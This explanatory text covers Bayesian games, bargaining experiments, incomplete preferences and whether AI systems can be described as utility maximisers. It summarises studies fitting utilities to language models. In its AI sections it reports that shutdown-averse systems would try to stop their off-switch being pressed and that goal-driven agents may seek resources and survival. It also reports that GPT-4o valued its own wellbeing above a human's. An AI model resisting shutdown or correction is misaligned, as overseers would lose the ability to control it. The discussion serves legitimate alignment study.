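Harsanyi avoided the regress by supposing that each player could be one of several types. A type specifies a player's payoffs and what the player believes about the others. In his model, a lottery picks everyone's type before the game starts. All the players know the lottery's probabilities, but each sees only their own type. Rosa can then use those probabilities to work out what each type of Karim would believe about her, so nobody has to specify the endless series of beliefs one by one.

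Suppose an hour is worth $24 to Rosa. She thinks there is a probability q that it is worth $10 to Karim, in which case he will certainly work. Otherwise it is worth $40 to him, and he will certainly skip. Her expected utilities are:

- working: q × (100 − 48) + (1 − q) × (60 − 48) = 12 + 40q
- skipping: q × 60 + (1 − q) × 0 = 60q

She should work if q is below 0.6. At q = 0.5, working gives her 32 and skipping gives her 30. At q = 0.7, working gives her 40 and skipping gives her 42.

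Each type of Karim has a strategy that is best whatever Rosa does, so his beliefs don't matter here. They would matter if each partner's rate could be anywhere from $20 to $30, with every value equally likely. In one equilibrium, each partner works if their own rate is below $25. Rosa then expects Karim to work half the time. If her rate is v, working gives her an average of 80 − 2v and skipping gives her 30, so working is better exactly when v is below $25. The same is true for Karim. An observer who can't see their rates might think they were tossing coins, although neither is choosing at random.

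*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part II* proves that the equilibria of the game with the imaginary lottery correspond exactly to those of the original game, provided that the players' beliefs could all have come from one lottery. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs don't meet this condition. The method still requires probabilities for the possible payoffs, and in the first example Rosa's choice changes if her estimate of q crosses 0.6.

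### Paying players in lottery tickets

Experimenters have a similar problem, because they control the money in a game but can't see the players' utilities. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, introduced a way to remove differences in attitude to risk. Two players bargained over how to divide a set of lottery tickets, as Roth and Schoumaker (1982) describe in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*. A player who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a fixed prize and otherwise won nothing. If the players failed to agree in time, both got nothing.

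As with Dana's packages, we can give the best result a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then, if players care only about their overall chance of winning the prize, holding 40% of the tickets has a utility of 0.4, whether they are cautious or bold.

The two players' prizes could be different. Players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more of the tickets, which brought their average winnings closer together. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, equal average winnings would require giving 80% of the tickets to the player with the $5 prize. These results contradict standard theories of bargaining, such as John Nash's, which use only the utilities that the players could get from each possible agreement and from failing to agree, and therefore predict that it makes no difference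 whether players know each other's prizes.

Perhaps the players cared about fairness in money, in which case the tickets didn't capture everything that mattered to them. Roth and Schoumaker propose instead that knowing the prizes changes what each player expects the other to accept. They imagine someone who has won 80% of the money from every previous opponent. The next opponent takes a serious risk by demanding more than 20%, even if the payoffs are the same as in any other game. In their experiment, bargainers with different expectations reached different agreements. Their proposal explains how expectations can influence a bargain when everyone knows the payoffs, but it doesn't rule out a concern for fairness.

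Lottery tickets also leave the value of time unknown. If an experimenter paid Rosa and Karim in tickets, we would still need to find out how many tickets an hour was worth to each of them.

### Testing the wrong game

Weibull argues that many experiments said to refute game theory have tested the wrong game. The main example is a small version of the ultimatum game, which Hodgson also discusses. The proposer can split $100 equally or keep $90 and offer $10, and the responder can reject only the unequal split. If the payoffs are just the dollar amounts, the proposer should offer $10 and the responder should accept.

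Real players often do neither. But the prediction was based on the assumptions that responders prefer $10 to nothing, that proposers know this, and that proposers want as much money as possible. If a responder would rather reject the unequal split, and the proposer knows it, game theory predicts that the proposer will offer the equal split. Each player can rank the three possible results in six ways without ties, so this one protocol could be any of 36 games.

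Adding a concern for equal shares to the payoffs isn't enough either, because payoffs can also depend on what the other player could have done. Weibull cites evidence that responders are more willing to accept a low offer when the proposer's only alternative was even lower. Guilt could similarly change Rosa and Karim's payoffs. Suppose an hour is worth $40 to both, but each would feel guilty about skipping while the other worked, and would pay $45 to avoid the feeling. Skipping while the other works is now worth 60 − 45 = 15, and working alongside the other is worth 20. Each wants to work if the other works and to skip if the other skips, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

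A harder problem arises when one player's preferences depend on another's. Weibull describes two people who toss a coin to decide who will divide $100, either equally or with $90 for the divider. Each wants to be generous if the other is generous, and selfish if the other is selfish. The protocol then has two consistent sets of payoffs, one if both players are generous and one if both are selfish. A protocol can also have no consistent set of payoffs. If a younger sister always adopts her older sister's preferences, and the older sister always changes hers to be different, no pair of rankings fits both sisters, so no game exists.

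This is the only case so far where payoffs may be undefined even though each player would have a definite ranking if she knew the other player's. Weibull expects it to be uncommon in economic settings. He also proves that at least one consistent set of payoffs exists if each player's utilities change continuously with the other players' utilities.

If a theorist can always blame a failed prediction on wrong payoffs, game theory seems as empty as Hodgson thinks utility theory is. To avoid this, Weibull proposes measuring preferences separately, for example by asking players to rank all possible results before they play. Players may have reason to lie if they expect opponents to see their answers, so he suggests having them play against computer programs that act on other people's stated preferences.

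Some failures are also hard to explain by payoffs. In one experiment Weibull describes, two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of their average wins a prize. The lower number always wins, so anyone who wants to win should choose zero. Many people choose higher numbers, much more likely because they misunderstand the game than because they want to lose.

### Payoffs that can't be merged

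Harsanyi's method assumes that each player has definite payoffs for the others to form beliefs about. If Rosa, like Nora the piano teacher, has no exact rate, Karim has nothing to assign probabilities to. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied this kind of game at the RAND Corporation. *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (Shapley, 1956) considers games whose payoffs are lists of separate amounts, such as ships, men and money, with unknown relative values.

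An equilibrium in such a game is a combination of strategies in which no player can switch strategies to get more of one thing without getting less of another. Shapley also defined a weaker kind, which requires only that no player can switch to get more of everything. In the games he studied, which had two opposed players and a finite number of strategies, we can find all the equilibria by giving each player a set of weights, adding up the weighted amounts and solving the ordinary game that results. The two players' weights can differ. The weights must all be positive for the stricter kind of equilibrium, but some can be zero for the weaker kind. Such an ordinary game always has an equilibrium if players can choose strategies at random, so the game with separate payoffs has one too.

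Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, extends the idea to preferences with gaps in general. We fill the gaps in every consistent way, find the equilibria of each completed game, and collect them all. In the case of Rosa and Karim, filling the gaps means choosing one rate for each of them from their range. If they don't choose at random, the equilibria are:

| Range for the value of an hour | Equilibria |
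|---|---|
| $32 to $45 | Neither works |
| $25 to $35 | Neither works, only Rosa works, or only Karim works |
| $15 to $55 | All four combinations |

There are often many equilibria because a combination is ruled out only if some player definitely prefers to switch, and players with wide gaps have few definite preferences. With a range of $15 to $55, Rosa has no clear preference between working and skipping, whatever Karim does. One of Bade's applications is to firms that care about both profits and sales and can't always tell whether more of one makes up for less of the other. A reviewer of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) reports that the usual methods for narrowing down the equilibria look less promising for these games.

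Weights can also miss some equilibria if players can't choose at random. Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, give an example in which a player's three strategies score (4, 4), (3, 6) and (6, 3) on two goals. Neither of the other strategies beats (4, 4) on both goals, so choosing (4, 4) can be part of an equilibrium, but no weights make it the best. A coin toss between the other two would average (4.5, 4.5), so a player who could toss a coin would never choose (4, 4). Nora's compromise of half an hour plus $14 failed for the same reason.

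Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, doubt that equilibrium is the right prediction. If Rosa can't rank her equilibrium strategy against the alternative, she has no clear reason to keep to it, and Karim has no clear reason to expect her to. Kokkala and colleagues would rule out a strategy only if another is definitely better against everything the opponent might reasonably do. This rules out working if the range is $32 to $45, but rules out nothing if it is $25 to $35, because Rosa might still work in case Karim skips. Both working then remains possible, though it isn't an equilibrium. Kokkala and colleagues also prove that learning more about the players' preferences can rule out more strategies but never bring one back.

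An analyst can therefore start with a wide range and narrow it only where narrowing it would change the answer. *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959) makes a similar suggestion. Finding all the equilibria of a game with unmerged payoffs can be extremely tedious, but it limits the comparisons anyone has to make between ships, men and money. To predict what Rosa and Karim will do if neither chooses at random, we need to ask each of them only whether an hour is worth more than $20 and, if so, whether it is worth more than $30.

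## Is utility maximisation well defined for a general intelligence?

An analyst who wants to know Rosa's and Karim's payoffs can ask them. With an AI system it is less clear what to ask about, because "its utility function" can refer to several things that need not match. A chess program, for example, may choose its moves by searching for the position with the highest estimated chance of winning, so it optimises that estimate. Its developers may have trained it by rewarding it for games it won against itself. An opponent who has studied its games may predict its moves best by assuming that it prefers attacking positions.

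People who say that a general intelligence would maximise utility usually mean that some utility function would fit its choices, whether or not it ever calculates an expected utility.

### The argument from exploitation

The usual argument for this claim relies on money pumps. Stephen Omohundro sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, identifies three premises:

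- Exploitability: an agent that breaks any of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
- Avoidance: a general intelligence won't accept such trades, because its developers will have worked hard to make it competent.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Exploitability and avoidance together imply that the system will satisfy the axioms. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, it can then be represented as maximising expected utility. Bales rejects all three premises.

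Exploitability doesn't support continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to remove any risk of some disaster, however small. The agent isn't certain to lose, since the penny does remove a risk, though paying it may look foolish. A system built to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It wouldn't necessarily be easy to cheat. A stranger who asked it for £100 and promised an infinite benefit would have to convince it that no other use of the money was more likely to produce one.

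Bales argues against avoidance by pointing out that some successful institutions have circular preferences. Companies face fierce competition, but many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a circular ranking. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. The example shows that an organisation can survive competition without a consistent ranking, but it is only suggestive, because a board can protect itself with rules against reopening old decisions.

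Bales also argues that immunity to money pumps matters less than it seems. To exploit a circular preference, someone has to know about it and have the right things to trade. Most real exploitation works through lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. An agent could also lose money without an exploiter if it happened to encounter the wrong trades in the wrong order, but that gives it a reason to be consistent only in situations it is likely to meet.

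Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend the effort teaching the system about finance, which might protect it better. Maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world takes more computation than any real system could perform, so a system could at best approximate it. And a system with circular preferences might not prefer a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor has to lack at least one of these preferences, and might pay to get A instead of C. That would be paying for a worse outcome by the original system's preferences.

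Describing a system as a utility maximiser is uninformative because, as we saw, any behaviour maximises some utility function. To predict what the system will do, we have to say what kind of utility function it is likely to have. We might study the systems that current training methods produce, or argue that simple functions are more likely. Bales gives the example of a function that adds one unit for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. A system with this function would probably have reasons to acquire resources and to survive. But that prediction depends far more on knowing the system's goal than on the mathematics of expected utility.

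Bales thinks a weaker argument may succeed, namely that development will tend to push systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they meet often or where people are likely to exploit them. He recommends using expected utility as one model among several, alongside game theory and looser ideas of pursuing a goal. This is reasonable, but it does little to support the charge that utility maximisation is vague. Bales shows that we can't be sure a general intelligence would satisfy the axioms. If one did, we could derive its utilities from its choices between gambles, as we did with Dana's.

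Those utilities might be very unlike a person's. *Utility Functions*, the economists' guide for theorists of artificial general intelligence, discusses functions that economists rarely study, such as ones that are unstable, ones that the system can rewrite, or ones in which each extra unit of something is worth more than the last. If an agent's utility for m dollars were m², it would swap a certain $10,000 for an even chance of $14,143 or nothing. It would recklessly make the same kind of bet again after every win and almost certainly end up with nothing, even though its payoffs would be well defined.

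### Leaving gaps on purpose

Some researchers think a general intelligence shouldn't have a single utility function even if it could. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) argues that utility functions cause problems when a system must pursue several objectives that can't be reduced to one another.

Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot tries to serve a human whose preferences it has to learn from her choices. The robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the human, who can then let it go ahead or switch it off. If the human is rational, the robot always does best by leaving her in charge. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it remains under her supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants.

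This matters for language models because developers often train them on people's choices between two answers, usually without letting people say that they can't compare the two. Suppose an AI assistant learns to handle bookings for Nora, the piano teacher, by repeatedly making her choose between $30 and a free hour. If it assumed she could rank every pair of options, it would treat her reversals as errors and have less reason to consult her. If it allowed for gaps in her preferences, it could recognise that the decision was hers to make.

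Benavoli and colleagues also discuss the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful system that lets people switch it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that a system that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and that a system that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. He also proved that any system discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The results seem to allow for a system whose preferences have a gap between the button being pressed and unpressed.

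Benavoli and colleagues instead propose deliberately giving up continuity and using lexicographic utilities, with obedience to a shutdown instruction ranked first. This has the same drawback as putting free time first. Almost anything the system did could slightly change the chance of disobeying, so its task might hardly ever affect its choices.

### When there is no average to maximise

Even a system with a utility for every outcome might have no expected utility to maximise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, in the form Bales uses, covers gambles with finitely many possible results. A general intelligence might have to consider infinitely many hypotheses about the world, and then the probability-weighted average of its utilities may not exist.

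De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers a large class of agents that alternate forever between acting and receiving a perception. Each agent assigns nonzero probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and has a utility function over endless sequences of perceptions. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined if the utility function has no upper limit and a program can find, for any number, an opening stretch of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility. If utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

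Expected utility can fail to converge because very short descriptions can specify enormous numbers. Suppose each extra symbol in the description of an environment makes that environment ten times less probable. Changing "10^10 units of utility" to "10^10^10" adds three symbols, so it makes the environment a thousand times less probable, but it multiplies the utility by a number with almost ten billion digits. De Blanc shows that utility must outweigh improbability in this way for infinitely many environments. Infinitely many of the probability-weighted utilities in a policy's expected utility are therefore at least 1, so the sum does not converge to a finite number.

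An agent that cared only about its bank balance in a year's time would have this problem if it used Bernoulli's logarithmic utility curve, since a logarithm has no upper limit. The problem can therefore arise for an agent with only one goal, and doesn't depend on trading money for time.

The simplest remedy is to put a limit on utility. If an agent's utility for m dollars is 1 − 1/m, and it never has less than $1, its utility always lies between 0 and 1 and every gamble has a definite average utility. But the limit makes a rich agent extremely cautious. With $1 million it has a utility of 0.999999, so it would refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-a-million chance of leaving it with $1, whatever the prize.

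De Blanc also suggests considering fewer environments, or using a utility function that no program can compute. Utility could also depend on the world itself instead of on perceptions. De Blanc considers the assumption about perceptions the most philosophically questionable, because it is like supposing that people care about seeing their friends and family but not about the people themselves. Without this assumption the theorem doesn't apply, though a similar argument might still work for some other utility functions.

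### When there is no best policy

A system can also lack a best policy even when every policy has a definite expected utility. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximises its total expected reward. They extend AIXI to a much wider range of utility functions and warn that some of these have no maximum.

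In their example, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. If it does so at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, and if it never does, it gets nothing.

| When the agent collects | Utility |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 |
| Step 10 | 0.9 |
| Step 100 | 0.99 |
| Never | 0 |

The agent should collect at some point, but whichever step it chooses, collecting one step later would be better. An agent that always waited one more step would never collect and would get nothing.

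The agent has only one goal, but it has no best policy because its utility function is discontinuous. As the agent waits longer, its history looks more and more like the history in which it never collects, but its utility approaches 1, while never collecting gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy always exists if the utility function is continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. For example, if every step of waiting reduced the reward by 2%, the agent would do best to collect at step 8. Without that reduction, the agent could still aim for a result that is good enough, such as collecting at step 100, which would bring its utility within 0.01 of the limit.

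Wyeth and Hutter discuss a further ambiguity in what counts as an outcome. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions partway through, and the utility function is incomplete until a theorist decides how to score a history that breaks off. Suppose an agent has two actions, and a reward at step t counts for 1/2^t of its face value. One action always pays 1, so repeating it for ever is worth ½ + ¼ + … = 1. The other pays 2, but each time there is an even chance that the predictions stop before it pays. If stopping means that the agent dies and gets nothing more, repeating this action is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = ⅔, and the agent should choose the first action. But stopping might mean only that the hypothesis gives no information about what comes next. If the agent then cautiously assumes the lowest possible reward, 1, for every missing step, the second action is worth 4/3 and is the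 better choice.

### Can one reward express several goals?

Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be expressed as a reward of this kind. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true.

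If the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are enough. The reward for each step is then just the change in utility. But a system might need an unlimited memory to calculate it. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the agent's preferences must meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. (This γ is a discount factor and has nothing to do with risk aversion.) If we add the same first step to two histories, the difference between their utilities may shrink by some factor γ, but this factor must depend only on the step we added. Utility then has the form

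U(step, then the rest) = reward for the step + γ × U(the rest)

This allows some interaction between goals. Suppose a program negotiates a contract for Ines, the laboratory technician, settling her bonus first and her leave second. It gets a reward of 0.5 for the full bonus and 0.5 for 20 days of leave. γ is 1 after a full bonus and 0.6 after no bonus.

| Bonus | Leave | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
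| None | None | 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0 |
| None | 20 days | 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| $10,000 | None | 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.5 |
| $10,000 | 20 days | 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 |

These are the utilities we found for Ines, who values leave more when she has money to spend. A plain sum of rewards couldn't produce them, because it would assign leave the same value with or without the bonus. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum is enough only if preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom, and that otherwise the system may need a multiplier like this one.

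Other precise goals can't be expressed by a single reward. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and they also consider goals with a hard limit. Suppose an operator wants the fastest journeys possible with average energy use of no more than 10 units. The operator prefers route A, which takes 30 minutes and uses 10 units, to route B, which takes 20 minutes but uses 12. Now suppose the taxi tosses a coin, taking the operator's choice of A or B on heads and route C, which takes 40 minutes and uses 4 units, on tails. Mixing B with C averages 30 minutes and 8 units, and mixing A with C averages 35 minutes and 7 units. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the operator now prefers the faster one, which uses B. This reversal violates independence, which any goal expressed by a single reward must satisfy.

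*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that there are many more ways to turn rewards into preferences if the reward can depend on more than the latest step.

A reward function also describes what developers trained a system on, which may differ from what the system learns to optimise. With language models, even the training target can be unclear, because developers often derive the reward from people's ratings of the model's answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares people's ratings of pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. It treats differences in the ratings as evidence that people constructed their judgements on the spot from the wording, much as some psychologists think people construct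 a price for their time.

### Fitting utilities to language models

We can also fit a utility function to a system's choices, regardless of how it was trained. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, including receiving $10, receiving $500,000, spending three hours on an infographic and the United States introducing a carbon tax. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

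Models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so the researchers treated each event's utility as random. It follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

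These utilities come from how reliably a model chooses one event over another, while Dana's came from the gambles she would accept. The two methods might not agree, so the researchers also asked the models about gambles. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its results.

Larger models were more consistent in other ways too. For the largest, preferences formed a circle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of events, and the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately than they did for small models. Not every pattern of choices would fit this well, because the method uses only 1,000 numbers, two for each event, to account for choices across 124,750 possible pairs.

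The method can't show whether a model's preferences are complete, however, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever event came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders did make the utilities fit better, but a model with a gap in its preferences could behave the same way. A researcher could distinguish indifference from a gap by slightly improving one of the events, as in the small-improvement argument, and checking whether the model then reliably chose it.

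### Exchange rates and wording

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the quantity. This is Bernoulli's curve again. To find how many American lives GPT-4o treated as equal to one Japanese life, they set the two curves equal and solved for N, which gave roughly 10. They also found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

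The curve makes these ratios very sensitive to differences in utility. If two goods have the same a, the ratio is 10 to 1 when their values of b differ by 2.3a, and 100 to 1 when they differ by 4.6a. When a is small, even a slight difference in utility produces a large exchange rate, so the ratios are less reliable than the ranking behind them.

The researchers checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated them into six other languages, rephrased them, added typos, changed the labels on the options and placed the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these variations.

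Later studies found larger shifts in related tests:

- *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked models which countries they preferred while writing, for example, a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Changing the type of writing shifted the answers far more than rephrasing the question did.
- *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 moral and practical dilemmas in two languages. Between two and six of each model's answers flipped, although two Anthropic models that the study compared kept the same order relative to each other.
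- *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in several languages. With the official wording, only one model showed a clear shift in one direction on economic questions between English and Spanish. With paraphrased questions, four did.
- *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for features such as a harbour view or a higher floor. In one of the two runs with the original wording, GPT-4o's price for a higher floor was close to zero. Some of Llama's prices with the original wording lay outside the usual range of its prices with reworded questions.

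These results don't directly contradict the high correlations, because a correlation can stay high when many close choices flip, as long as the extremes keep their places. But an exchange rate depends on small differences that a change of wording can reverse. The effect of context is harder to interpret than the effect of wording. A model that writes a school essay may be imitating the opinions people usually express in such essays, in which case the fitted utilities describe the kind of writer it is imitating.

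### What an AI assistant charges for an hour

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured how language models trade money against a user's time. They told six models to manage a user's appointments and offered payments for waiting longer. The user had nothing else to do that day and could wait in a comfortable room. The researchers varied the payment and calculated the sum at which each model would accept half the time. They then repeated the test with prompts written as if the user were describing the same situation and asking for help.

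| Model | Price of an hour's wait | Price when the user asks in the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 |

Prices can differ between models without being inconsistent, as they can between Dana and her brother, though at most one can be right for a particular user. The differences between the columns are harder to defend, because the wait and the money are the same. Translation also changed Llama's price, from €0.96 in English to €6.14 in French and above €1,000 in Chinese. When the researchers asked Mixtral to reason before answering, its price fell from €7.95 to €0.55.

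Some answers don't fit any utility function that rises with money. DeepSeek tended to refuse payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting, although it accepted sums close to them. Every model also refused or undervalued free money in at least one kind of situation, such as €1,000 for no wait. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. This could be a good reason if the model expected to be cheated, but it can't explain the refusals of round numbers.

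All six models date from 2024, so these prices are weak evidence about newer systems. The prices also reflect how a model acts for someone else. An assistant that misjudges the user can put the wrong value on the user's time even if its own preferences are consistent.

### Do the fitted utilities guide behaviour?

If a utility function describes what a system is trying to achieve, the system should work harder for outcomes with higher utility. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven newer models. They first repeated the fitting procedure with religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting.

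They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was among the model's favourites in one version of each prompt and among its least favourite in the other. Other language models judged the 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which version each entry came from.

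| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" as a description of the model | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

Only the comparison between preferred and less preferred outcomes was indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. They also took some account of the sponsor's promise, because their work got worse when winning would have paid for something harmful. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful outcomes, so this effect might be a trained response rather than a sign of a general utility function.

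The models may also have doubted that any sponsor would pay, in which case even a strong preference would have had little effect. Other evidence is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but not, in general, how well they performed tasks. The fitted utilities therefore describe how these models answer questions about their preferences and predict some related behaviour, but the models don't seem to optimise them when writing an essay.

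Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure whether a system is pursuing any goal. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so they compare how likely two procedures are to produce a given policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function that gives rewards in only a few situations, then finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible by that function. If the second procedure is four times as likely to produce the policy, the policy scores 4. In artificial worlds with ten states, high-scoring policies tended to keep more options within reach and rarely stayed in the same state.

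Xu and Rivera also adapted the idea to a language model, Llama 2. They trained some versions to predict every word-sized piece of text in a set of maths solutions, and others to predict only one or ten randomly chosen pieces of each solution. A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could tell these versions apart, even on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, but a model trained to predict only a few pieces of text needn't be pursuing a goal.
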